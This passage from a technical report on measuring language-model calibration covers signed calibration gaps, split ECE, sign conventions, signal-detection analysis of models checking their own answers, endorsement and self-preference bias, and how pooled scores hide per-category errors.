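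Papers also use different denominators for the "overconfidence rate". *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) defines it as the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong, or c / (a + c) in the table of four cells. By that measure, GPT-4o scored 15% across languages and Llama 3.1 8B scored 49%. GPT-4's result on Natural Questions in the first paper by Ni and colleagues would be 37% by their definition and 45% by this one. The conditional rate shows users how far to trust a confident answer, but it doesn't reflect how often the model is confident, so a model that is confident in only one answer out of a thousand, and gets that one wrong, scores 100%.

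### Signed ECE and its two parts

For probabilities, the obvious repair to ECE is to drop the absolute value. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, did this when they compared methods for making image and text classifiers better calibrated:

signed ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × (accₘ − confₘ)

This is just the signed gap with its sign reversed, so the number of bins makes no difference to it.

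As with the gap, opposite errors can cancel in signed ECE. Seligmann and colleagues consider this a minor problem in practice because most of their classifiers erred in one direction on nearly all predictions, but they still report ordinary ECE alongside the signed version. Reporting both is worthwhile for language models too.

A better repair keeps the two directions apart. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, split calibration error into an overconfident and an underconfident part. Adapted to confidence in an answer, the split is:

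over part = average of max(confidence − accuracy at that confidence, 0)

under part = average of max(accuracy at that confidence − confidence, 0)

The two parts add up to the calibration error, and their difference is the signed gap. For Baruch, the made-up quiz respondent with a gap of zero and an ECE of 0.12, each part is 0.06. For yes-or-no judgements coded as 1 and 0, the over part equals the overconfidence rate and the under part equals the conservativeness rate.

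The adaptation matters because Berta and colleagues define over- and underconfidence differently. They call a two-class model overconfident when the class it favours is less likely than it predicts. Suppose a language model gives some answers a 10% chance of being correct, and 20% of them are. This report calls the model underconfident in those answers. Berta and colleagues would call it overconfident, because it predicts "wrong" with 90% confidence and only 80% of the answers are wrong. Applying their method to P(True) scores without the adaptation therefore reverses the labels for all confidence below 50%.

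Estimating the two parts is harder than defining them, because nobody observes the true accuracy at a given confidence. Binned ECE substitutes the observed accuracy in each bin. Chance pushes that accuracy above or below the confidence, and the absolute value turns both into error, so even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive ECE. Berta and colleagues avoid this by judging the direction on one set of answers and measuring the error on another:

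1. Divide the graded answers into five groups.
2. Use four of the groups to fit a function that predicts accuracy from confidence.
3. For each answer in the fifth group, see whether the predicted accuracy is below or above the model's confidence.
4. If it is below, add confidence minus outcome to the over part, where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If it is above, add outcome minus confidence to the under part.
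5. Repeat with each group held out in turn, and divide both totals by the number of answers.

An answer with 90% confidence and a predicted accuracy of 80% adds 0.90 to the over total if it is wrong and subtracts 0.10 if it is right. The calculation uses only whether the predicted accuracy is above or below the confidence, so the function that predicts accuracy can be quite crude. Putting an answer on the wrong side lowers the estimate on average, so the method tends to understate miscalibration rather than find it where there is none.

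Berta and colleagues tested their estimator of total calibration error on 176 classifiers of tabular data, using outcomes generated from known probabilities so they knew the true error. ECE with 15 equal-width bins overestimated the error in 88% of runs, with a median estimate 1.33 times the true value. Their estimator overestimated it in 27% of runs, with a median of 0.84 times the true value. They demonstrated the split on simulated predictions, including a mixed case in which the two parts came out equal. The smallest test set in the benchmark had 915 predictions, many more than a typical knowledge category contains. The plain signed gap avoids ECE's upward bias because it takes no absolute values, so it is the safer score for a small category.

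Even the split doesn't show how concentrated the errors are. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) points out that an ECE of 0.05 could come from moderate errors spread over many answers, or from a small cluster of very confident wrong answers in an otherwise well-calibrated set. The same is true of an over part of 0.05. The second pattern is more dangerous, and finding it requires looking at individual wrong answers.

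### Check which way the sign points

A positive score means different things in different papers. Michael and colleagues subtract accuracy from confidence, so a positive score means overconfidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) does the same, and found that every instruction-tuned model in its main group was overconfident on MMLU-Pro, a harder, ten-option version of MMLU. Seligmann and colleagues subtract confidence from accuracy, so a positive score means underconfidence.

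The reversed convention is still in use. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tests whether the items that language models recommend exist in a shop's or site's catalogue, and how sure the models are that they do. On a catalogue of toys, only 39% to 51% of the recommended items existed. The study reports gaps of −24.4 to −42.7 points for the four models, which indicate large overconfidence, but a reader used to the other convention would take them for large underconfidence.

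Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, have both conventions in one paper. Their signed ECE is negative for overconfidence, but the new score they propose is positive for it. For confidence p and outcome y, the new score is the average of:

(p − y) × ln(p / (1 − p))

A wrong answer at 90% confidence adds 1.98, and a right one subtracts 0.22. Sumler and colleagues describe this as penalizing overconfidence more heavily, which is true only of single answers. Nine right answers and one wrong one at 90% add up to zero, as they should for a calibrated model. At the same confidence, 80% accuracy raises the average score as much as 100% accuracy lowers it. Unlike the signed gap, this score gives more weight to calibration errors at extreme confidence. A calibration error at 99% has about twice the weight of one of the same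 size at 90%, and one at 50% has none. Below 50% the logarithm is negative, so the score reverses the labels, as Berta and colleagues' split does.

The sign of a change in a score can also vary in meaning, even within one paper. In Kale's October paper, a positive change in ECE means that calibration improved when the comparison is between confidence before and after answering, but that it got worse when the comparison is between English and Marathi.

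The surest way to get the sign right is to ignore the published one and recompute the gap from mean confidence and accuracy. If a paper doesn't give both, a reliability diagram with confidence on the horizontal axis can be used instead, because points below the diagonal always mean overconfidence.

### A worked example with 100 chemistry questions

Suppose a model answers 100 chemistry questions and gets 60 right. It gives a yes-or-no judgement of each answer at generation and another at verification:

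| Judged correct | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| At both moments | 46 | 18 |
| Only at generation | 4 | 2 |
| Only at verification | 6 | 10 |
| At neither | 4 | 10 |

At generation, the model was confident in 46 + 4 = 50 right answers and 18 + 2 = 20 wrong ones. At verification, it was confident in 46 + 6 = 52 right answers and 18 + 10 = 28 wrong ones. The scores follow:

| | Generation | Verification | Change |
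|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Overconfidence rate | 20% | 28% | +8 points |
| Conservativeness rate | 10% | 8% | −2 points |
| Alignment | 70% | 64% | −6 points |
| Signed gap | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.10 |

Both judgements concern the same frozen answers, so accuracy cancels out of the change in the gap. The +0.10 means only that the model accepted ten more answers when checking than when answering. Grading errors don't affect the change, because they shift both gaps equally. However, we can't tell from the change alone whether checking helped. A rise from −0.20 to −0.10 would bring mean confidence closer to accuracy, but here the gap was already positive, so the rise moved mean confidence further from accuracy.

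The two rates show that checking added eight confident errors and removed only two needless doubts. The gap weights the two kinds of error equally, which may not suit the application. In *SVR*, Chen, Lin and Wang (2026) trained a small model to solve maths problems in several rounds and to use its own verdict and confidence to decide when to stop. In such a system, overconfidence makes the model stop at a wrong answer, and underconfidence makes it revise a right answer, which may spoil it. Their training reward includes an extra penalty for calling a wrong answer correct. If the chemistry model's verification-time judgements controlled a system like this, it would return 28 wrong answers and send 8 right ones back for revision.

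The eight cells contain information that the rates at the two moments don't. They show that the net change of ten came from 16 judgements that went from no to yes and 6 that went from yes to no. Another model could have exactly the same rates with these counts:

| Judged correct | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| At both moments | 42 | 8 |
| Only at generation | 8 | 12 |
| Only at verification | 10 | 20 |
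| At neither | 0 | 0 |

This second model changed 50 of its judgements, compared with 22 for the first. Its net change of +0.10 is less certain, with a standard error of about 0.07 compared with 0.05 for the first model, because more changes in both directions make the net change vary more by chance.

The cells also show that, once we know the first judgement, the check hardly helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Among the 30 answers that the first model doubted at generation, the check accepted 6 of the 10 right ones (60%) and 10 of the 20 wrong ones (50%). Among the 70 it had trusted, the check rejected 4 of the 50 right ones (8%) and 2 of the 20 wrong ones (10%). In the 22 cases where the two judgements disagreed, the generation-time judgement was correct 14 times and the verification-time judgement 8 times.

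This requires two readable judgements for every question. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* separates whether a model gives a readable confidence from whether that confidence is calibrated. If a model gives no usable judgement at verification for the hardest questions, and the experimenter drops those questions from only the verification side, the two gaps will describe different sets of questions. The change between the gaps will then include a difference in accuracy that checking did not cause.

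### Published scores on pairs of judgements

A few papers define scores directly on pairs of judgements, but most of these scores measure consistency without checking whether the answers are right. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) starts with a simple definition, which counts a model's freely generated answer as consistent if the model says yes when asked whether it is correct. On the chemistry questions this gives 80%, which is the mean verification-time confidence. A model that accepts all its own answers gets 100%. The paper calls this definition naive and then revises it.

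*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model is consistent if the answers it gives a probability above zero when answering are exactly those it accepts when checking. By this standard, the 20 chemistry answers that the model produced and then rejected are all faults. But 12 of them were wrong, so the model was right to reject those. The paper aims to make the model more accurate by making the two roles agree. That may be a good aim for training, but agreement doesn't measure over- or underconfidence.

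Kale's change in ECE does take accuracy into account, though not direction.

Results by subject appear in Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Mirage of Mastery*, which compares repeated judgements of whether a task is feasible. A model first invents a task that it says it can solve and confirms this in a second prompt. The researchers then make three altered versions. They replace technical terms with equivalents, translate the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and change the numbers by about 15%. The model has to solve each version or declare it infeasible. Their main score, MIRAGE, is the average share of altered versions that the model declares infeasible:

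MIRAGE = (1/m) Σᵢ (infeasible versions of task i / n)

Here m is the number of original tasks and n is the number of altered versions of each. With 34 original tasks per field, the results were:

| Model | Science | Technology | Engineering | Medicine | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Large | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
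| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Kale and Nadadur interpret high scores as overconfidence. In their view, the models had memorized solutions to familiar problems and mistook this for an ability to solve similar ones, above all in science and medicine. The pattern is clear enough for science, but medicine's average score across the four models is only 0.61, the same as technology's, and medicine was Mistral's lowest-scoring field.

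The larger difficulty is that the score doesn't involve grading any answers. If a model accepts a task and then refuses a variant, it may have been overconfident the first time or underconfident the second. The selection of tasks also biases the score against the models. Every original task is one that the model had already called feasible twice, so random changes in its judgement can only appear as refusals. A model that decided at random in the last step would score 0.50. Changing the numbers in a problem can also make it unsolvable, and then refusing is correct. Kale and Nadadur checked a tenth of the altered tasks by hand.

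Their second score, SKEW, is the share of pairs among the original task and its three versions on which the model's judgements differ. A model that refuses two of the three versions scores 0.67, but one that refuses all three scores only 0.50, because its judgements on those versions then match. SKEW therefore can't be lower than half of MIRAGE. Mistral's MIRAGE of 0.96 in science would require a SKEW of at least 0.48, but the paper reports 0.34, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

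An earlier paper, *Line of Duty* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025), comes closer to a signed score by category. It lets models set their own limits on which tasks are feasible and then tests whether they keep to them. It reports that the models' "confidence balance" swings between overconfidence and conservatism depending on the type of task, and that the models were weakest on awareness of time and understanding of context. But this too concerns judgements of whether a task is feasible, not whether a finished answer is correct.

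None of these scores combines both judgements of the same answer with its grade and keeps the sign. It's easy to construct one that does, though the following is an untested construction and not a published measure:

persistent gap = (wrong answers accepted both times − right answers doubted both times) / N

The first chemistry model's persistent gap is (18 − 4) / 100 = +0.14. Judgements that changed contribute −0.04 at generation and +0.06 at verification, which gives total gaps of +0.10 and +0.20. The second model's persistent gap is +0.08, and its changed judgements contribute +0.02 and +0.12. More of the first model's overconfidence therefore remains when it judges its answers a second time. A system that released only the answers the model accepted both times would release 18 wrong answers from the first model and 8 from the second. It would also withhold 14 of the first model's right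 answers and 18 of the second's.

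## Checking whether the verifier simply tends to say yes

A model may accept its own answer because it is confident in that answer, or because it accepts most answers it is shown. The tendency to judge a presented answer correct whether or not it is, called endorsement bias, can easily be mistaken for overconfidence in a particular subject. Suppose a model accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones in every subject. In history, where it answers 90% of the questions correctly, its signed gap is −0.02. In law, where it answers 40% correctly, the gap is +0.38. The gap is larger in law only because the model gets more questions wrong there and so has more wrong answers to accept.

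### Separating leniency from discrimination

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates a readiness to say yes from an ability to tell right from wrong. It starts with two rates:

hit rate H = right answers accepted / all right answers

false-alarm rate F = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

The theory assumes that every answer gives the checker some impression of correctness, and that the checker accepts the answer if this impression exceeds a threshold. The impressions from right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

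d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The checker leans towards yes if c is negative and towards no if c is positive. In a small category, either rate can easily be exactly 0 or 1, which makes z infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of accepted answers and 1 to the total before calculating each rate.

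For the first chemistry model, which had 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, the results are:

| | Generation | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50/60 = 0.83 | 52/60 = 0.87 |
| False-alarm rate | 20/40 = 0.50 | 28/40 = 0.70 |
| d′ | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| c | −0.48 | −0.82 |

When checking its answers, the model said yes more often and separated right from wrong answers less well (a lower d′). The rise in its signed gap from +0.10 to +0.20 therefore looks more like leniency than new evidence for its answers. But with only 100 questions, each d′ has a standard error of almost 0.3, so the fall in d′ could be chance.

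These numbers measure a model's tendency to say yes, but not its cause. A model may accept a wrong answer because it accepts nearly everything, because the answer resembles its own, or because it judges that particular answer to be correct. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter has to change the answer or its apparent author and see whether the verdict changes.

### Planting wrong answers

One control is to show the model wrong answers that it didn't produce. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, did this with Gemma 3 27B. In the main experiment the model answered 7,227 trivia questions, then saw each answer again under the label "Your answer" and judged it with a Y or an N. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, for a d′ of 1.67 and a c of −1.34. (The paper calls this criterion "conservative", but the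 usual term for a negative c is liberal.)

For 1,929 of the questions, GPT-4o then wrote three wrong answers: a plausible one, a related but clearly wrong one, and one from an unrelated field. The prompt now called the answer "the candidate's answer".

| Wrong answer shown | Accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 59% | 1.78 | −1.14 |
| Plausible | 31% | 2.57 | −0.78 |
| Related but clearly wrong | 11% | 3.07 | −0.33 |
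| Unrelated | 2% | 5.08 | −0.14 |

(The last row doesn't quite add up, since its d′ and c imply that the model accepted 0.8% of the unrelated answers.)

Gemma clearly doesn't accept just anything. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the change in c to a bias towards self-generated answers in one place and to the difficulty of the check in another, but a checker whose standards never changed would produce the same pattern. The hit rate stayed at 97% or higher throughout, so almost all the change came from the false-alarm rate. When only z(F) falls, d′ rises by the same amount and c rises by half of it, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which moves even if the threshold doesn't. Comparing c between conditions, or between knowledge categories, is therefore risky when the wrong answers differ in plausibility.

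The comparison between Gemma's own errors and the plausible planted ones has another weakness. The planted answers accompanied all 1,929 questions. Gemma had answered most of these correctly, and on those it could easily reject a rival answer. A fairer test of self-favouring would plant answers only on the questions Gemma had missed, since its own errors all come from those.

Gemma's lean towards yes also depended on the task. In a separate test, it had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. On the neutral items, Gemma accepted 55% of its right answers and 34% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.53 and a c of +0.15, a slight lean towards no. On the entailment and contradiction items, it accepted nearly all its answers. An endorsement bias measured on trivia may not apply to another knowledge category, so each category needs its own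 planted answers.

### Adding up confidence in answers that exclude each other

Multiple-choice questions allow a check that needs no answer key. If exactly one of four options is right, a coherent model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. If the total is S, as a proportion, the average confidence in an option is (S − 1) / 4 higher than the share of options that are right.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked six open models how confident they were in each of the four options on MMLU questions, one option at a time. Average total confidence across the four options was about 198% to 315%, depending on how they asked for it, when the prompt presented each option as the model's own answer, and about 135% to 243% when it presented each option as the user's. The signed gap over all options was therefore +0.25 to +0.54 in the first case and +0.09 to +0.36 in the second.

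High confidence in one option can't produce a total of 315%, so the models must have endorsed options that exclude each other. High confidence from such a check is therefore weak evidence that a model believes a particular answer, unless the experimenter has also asked about the alternatives. The total doesn't show how overconfident the models were in the option they would have chosen, because most of the excess over 100% may lie on the other three.

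### Changing the apparent author

The lower totals for answers attributed to the user illustrate what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call ownership bias. As described earlier, models are more confident in an answer when it appears in the assistant's turn than when it appears in the user's message. The bias appeared for both right and wrong options. On average it was smallest with P(True) and largest with verbal phrases, but it varied greatly between models. With stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 for Qwen3 30B. For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, it was 8 points with P(True), 11 with stated percentages and 22 with verbal phrases.

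The bias also appeared on open-ended questions. The average difference was 10 to 20 points on school maths problems, depending on the method, and 8 to 11 points on TruthfulQA.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would produce the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model is more confident in an answer in its own turn because it assumes it had a reason to give it. In the main experiment, however, the researchers put all four options in the assistant's turn, including at least three that the model wouldn't have picked. Attribution alone can therefore raise a model's confidence in an answer it never produced.

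The size of the effect is less certain, because the two prompts differed in more than the answer's author. In the version for stated percentages, the assistant prompt included an instruction to answer the question and later referred to "your answer". The user prompt introduced a question "with answer" and referred to "the answer". Some of the effect may come from these differences in wording. Anyone repeating the experiment should keep the rest of the wording the same.

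### Comparing a model's errors with other models' errors

Removing the label "your answer" doesn't make a model treat its own errors like anyone else's. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six open models that read both images and text on five sets of medical image questions. Each model answered the questions and then judged its frozen answers in a fresh context, much as in the paired procedure. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. The results for the five question sets imply that they accepted about 84% of their right ones, so d′ was only about 0.4 and c about −0.8.

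To find out whether the models were lenient in general or only with their own answers, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge every wrong answer from all six, without telling them which model had written it. This produced 122,364 judgements of 20,394 wrong answers. A regression then controlled for differences in how readily each model accepted answers and in how easy its own errors were to accept.

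For all six models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still higher when the model had produced it itself, between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. A model that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept 78% of its own comparable errors at an odds ratio of 2.32, and 93% at 8.53.

When the models solved the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time, so endorsement bias does not explain all of this. A model that misreads a scan the same way twice will accept its earlier answer because it matches the new reading. A model's extra acceptance of its own errors may therefore be mostly genuine overconfidence, while its acceptance of other models' errors is better evidence of a general tendency to say yes.

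The models might also prefer their own style. Jin and colleagues checked this with 1,200 answers, half right and half wrong. The models favoured their own answers in both halves, but on average the preference was 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers (95% confidence interval 2 to 12). Much of this average came from Gemma 4, whose difference was 26 points. Without it, the average would be about 3 points, and two of the other five models favoured their own answers more strongly when those answers were right. The experiment gives good evidence that models favour their own answers, but weaker evidence that they favour their own errors in particular.

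### A model that looks harsh on itself

Models don't always look generous when they judge their own work. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had four models write test items by introducing flaws into questions and their source texts. All four then judged whether each item met the instructions. On the simpler of two benchmarks, the models passed 91% of their own items on average and 82% of one another's. But Claude 4 Sonnet passed only 76% of its own items, while the other models passed 97% of them. (An appendix gives 88% instead of 76%, which is still below the other models' 97%.) On the harder benchmark, Claude 4 Sonnet passed 70% of its own items and the other models passed 97% of them.

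Muhamed and colleagues describe this as negative self-bias. The comparison shows that Claude was harsher on its own items than the other models were, but Claude may be just as strict with other models' items. Checking this would require the share of those items that Claude passed.

Amazon's Nova Pro has the opposite problem. It passed 98.5% of its own items on the harder benchmark, while the other models passed only 55.5% of them, an apparent self-preference of 43 percentage points. But Nova Pro passed virtually every item on that benchmark, whoever wrote it, so its general tendency to say yes explains much of the gap.

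The average over all four models is more reliable than these individual figures. In a complete grid, every model counts equally as author and as judge in both averages, so differences in strictness and quality cancel out. The remaining 9 points suggest that models generally favor their own work. Claude's case is still a good reason to measure each model separately, because a correction that assumes this bias could make a strict judge underconfident.

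### A stricter checker may not discriminate better

Making an overly lenient checker stricter may not make it better at finding errors. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange and looked for ways to screen models' answers without an answer key. It tested these screening methods on 500 answers that five models gave to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark with known answers. Only 65 of the 500 answers were right.

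The paper reports accuracy, precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) and recall, which is the hit rate. These are enough to recover the false-alarm rates, and from them d′ and c:

| Checker | Accuracy of verdicts | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, plain prompt | 22% | 91% | 89% | 0.11 | −1.27 |
| o3-mini, plain prompt | 24% | 97% | 87% | 0.75 | −1.50 |
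| o3, plain prompt | 58% | 78% | 45% | 0.92 | −0.33 |
| o3, three-stage pipeline | 82% | 34% | 11% | 0.81 | +0.81 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro pipelines, both must accept | 85% | 25% | 6% | 0.91 | +1.14 |

An answer has to pass every one of the pipeline's repeated checks. Compared with the plain o3 prompt, the two-model version raised accuracy from 58% to 85%, but d′ didn't improve. Nearly all the gain came from rejecting more answers, and a checker that rejected every answer would have scored 87%. The strictness was still useful to Nie and colleagues, who wanted to spare human reviewers from reading bad answers, because precision rose from 21% to 40%. The two plain prompts with the lowest accuracy did badly for different reasons. Claude could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, while o3-mini had useful information but an extremely lenient threshold.

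The same distinction matters for the bias that Nie and colleagues found when models judged their own and related models' answers. They measured it as the signed gap, the share of answers the checker accepted minus the share that were right. With simple prompts, Gemini greatly overrated itself, Claude overrated every model, and OpenAI's models overrated one another. The o3 pipeline largely removed this bias, yet most of the answers it accepted were wrong. Of all the answers it judged, 64 were right and it accepted 71, a gap of about +1 point, but only 22 of those 71 were right.

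Jin and colleagues used a narrower check that mainly reduced leniency but also improved discrimination somewhat. Their method has the model answer the image question again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers differ, the model writes a question about the visual detail that would decide between them, then answers it from the image with both answers hidden. Finally, it decides which answer that observation supports. Average acceptance of wrong answers fell from 73% to 40%, and acceptance of right answers fell from 84% to 62%. These averages imply that c rose from about −0.8 to nearly 0, and d′ from about 0.4 to 0.6.

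### When generating and checking disagree

Researchers call a mismatch between the answers a model gives and the answers it accepts the generator-validator gap. A gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model has hidden knowledge, in the sense that it can recognise right answers it can't produce. Accuracy at answering questions also isn't comparable with accuracy at judging answers, because a verdict has only two possible values, and always saying no scores well when few answers are right. Nie and colleagues use such a comparison to make a similar argument for hidden knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, o3 answered 20% of the questions correctly but judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy.

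A model can also give mismatched results on a particular answer without contradicting itself. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gemma 2 2B. The model said yes when asked whether poodles are mammals, but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability as the continuation of "A poodle is a kind of". These results are compatible because "dog" is a more natural continuation. The results in the paper's other example are harder to reconcile. "Fruit" was the model's most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of", yet it said no when asked whether olives are fruit. Here the model rejected a correct answer, so the check made it look less knowledgeable than its generation did.

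Rodriguez and colleagues measure the gap as the correlation between a model's generation and validation scores over many candidate answers, both right and wrong. They then train the validator to rank answers as the generator does. On questions about which category a thing belongs to, the training raised the correlation from 0.76 to 0.94 but lowered the validator's AUROC, which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, from 0.970 to 0.935.

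Models that agree with their own answers more often may even be more prone to certain mistakes. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten leading models to respond to requests, such as giving an example of a concept, and then to judge whether their own output fitted the request. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after adjustment for their scores on medical exam questions (p = 0.036). Within a single model, however, greater consistency on a concept didn't predict more mistakes about it. Ten models is a small sample, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate consistency from endorsement bias.

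Disagreement is partly systematic, however. Kumaran and colleagues found that, among Gemma's wrong trivia answers, the probability of the answer's tokens predicted which ones the model would later reject no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48. The confidence Gemma had stated when answering predicted these rejections with an AUROC of 0.74. The later check therefore used some information that the token probabilities didn't contain.

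But Gemma often failed to correct the wrong answers it rejected. When given the chance, it changed 97% of them, and only about a third of the replacements were right. A rejection is therefore a better reason to look up the answer or abstain than to trust the model's next answer.

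## How an overall score hides errors in single categories

A set of questions that mixes several knowledge categories can have a signed gap of zero even though every category in it has a large one. Suppose the first chemistry model from the worked example also answers 100 history questions and gets 90 right. At generation it is confident in 80 of its history answers, and 5 of those 80 are wrong. Here are its generation-time results for both subjects:

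| | History | Chemistry | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Mean confidence | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Overconfidence rate | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Conservativeness rate | 15% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Signed gap | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |

The pooled gap doesn't match the gap in either subject. One chemistry answer in five is a confident mistake, compared with one history answer in twenty. The model's confidence is too high in chemistry and too low in history, but someone who saw only the last column would find no reason to adjust it in either direction. The pooled rates do show that the model makes both kinds of error. However, they would also be 12.5% each if the model made the two errors equally often within each subject, in which case neither subject would have a gap.

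### An ECE of zero with errors of 15 points

ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's error, so errors in different bins can't cancel, but errors within the same bin can. Suppose the model now gives all 200 answers a probability of 0.8, and gets 95% of the history questions and 65% of the chemistry questions right. All the answers fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so ECE is zero. Computed separately for each subject, ECE is 0.15 in both. A system that releases answers with at least 80% confidence would have the expected error rate of 20% overall, but 35% in chemistry and 5% in history.

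Using more bins doesn't reveal the category errors, because all the answers have the same confidence. Splitting the score into overconfidence and underconfidence, as Berta and colleagues do, doesn't reveal them either. Their method compares confidence with the accuracy of all answers at that confidence, regardless of category, so both parts are zero.

The Brier score does get worse, but it gives no clue to the cause. It is 0.16 for this model, and would be 0.1375 if the model had given 0.95 in history and 0.65 in chemistry. The difference of 0.0225 is the grouping loss, the cost of giving the same confidence to answers with different chances of being right. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, divide the Brier score into three parts:

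Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

If the questions within each subject are equally hard for the model, the three parts are 0, 0.0225 and 0.1375. The usual split into reliability and resolution, described earlier, has no separate term for the grouping loss, so it puts the whole 0.16 into the term that doesn't depend on confidence, as if none of it could be reduced.

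Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in an older model, Mistral 7B. They asked it when each of about 5,000 people was born and measured confidence by the agreement among repeated answers. The reliability diagram for everyone together was close to the diagonal. When they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The error hidden by the overall diagram, called grouping loss, was small on average, although a small average can still include large errors for a few groups. Its estimated lower bound was 0.0021, compared with a calibration loss of 0.0134.

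### Why pooling can't raise the error

The two examples follow from a general rule. Take all the answers from category k that fall into confidence bin m, subtract the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) from the confidence in each, and add up the differences. Call the total dₖₘ. It is positive if the model is overconfident in those answers and negative if it is underconfident. With N answers in all:

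|pooled gap| = (1/N) × |Σₘ Σₖ dₖₘ|

pooled ECE = (1/N) × Σₘ |Σₖ dₖₘ|

weighted average of category ECEs = (1/N) × Σₘ Σₖ |dₖₘ|

The three formulas differ only in when they take the absolute value. The gap does so after adding everything up, pooled ECE after adding up the categories within each bin, and the weighted average before adding anything up. By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. Therefore:

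|pooled gap| ≤ pooled ECE ≤ weighted average of category ECEs

For the model that always gives a confidence of 0.8, the total is −15 in history and +15 in chemistry. The three quantities are 0, 0 and 0.15.

Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, proved the first inequality for classifiers in general. They write the gap as the difference between two quantities:

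signed gap = (mean confidence in wrong answers × share wrong) − (mean doubt about right answers × share right)

Doubt is one minus confidence. If the judgements are yes or no, the two products equal the overconfidence rate and the conservativeness rate, so this formula extends both rates to probabilities.

The pooled gap and pooled ECE are equal in size when no two bins err in opposite directions. Pooled ECE equals the weighted average of the categories' ECEs when no two categories err in opposite directions within the same bin. The second condition holds if the model is overconfident everywhere or if the categories never share a bin, for example because all the history answers have 95% confidence and all the chemistry answers have 65%.

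When judgements are yes or no, coded as confidence of 1 or 0, pooled ECE always equals the weighted average of the categories' ECEs. Confidence of 1 can't be too low and confidence of 0 can't be too high, so two categories can't err in opposite directions within the same bin. In the first example, ECE is 0.20 in history, 0.30 in chemistry and 0.25 for both together. The pooled gap there is zero because the two categories' gaps cancel, but pooled ECE loses only the direction of the errors.

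The second inequality requires the same bins for every category and weights proportional to the number of questions. It can fail with an unweighted average. Suppose 90 of 100 answers come from a category that is overconfident in every bin, with an ECE of 0.20, and the other 10 come from a category with an ECE of zero. The pooled ECE is 0.18, but the unweighted average of the two categories' ECEs is 0.10.

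### Cancellation and dilution

An overall score can also look good because the badly calibrated category is small. This dilution can happen without any errors in the opposite direction. Comparing pooled ECE with the weighted average of the category ECEs distinguishes dilution from cancellation. If pooled ECE is much lower than the average, errors have cancelled. If the two values are close and one category is far worse than the rest, that category's error has been diluted.

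A correction can lower pooled ECE and still make some categories worse. Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, tested models on multiple-choice questions in four domains, including law and finance. They used the probability of the chosen letter as confidence and adjusted it in all four domains with one temperature, a single number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. Pooled ECE fell, but ECE rose in some domains. This could happen because the domains that got worse contain few of the questions (dilution), because opposite errors in other domains offset theirs (cancellation), or both.

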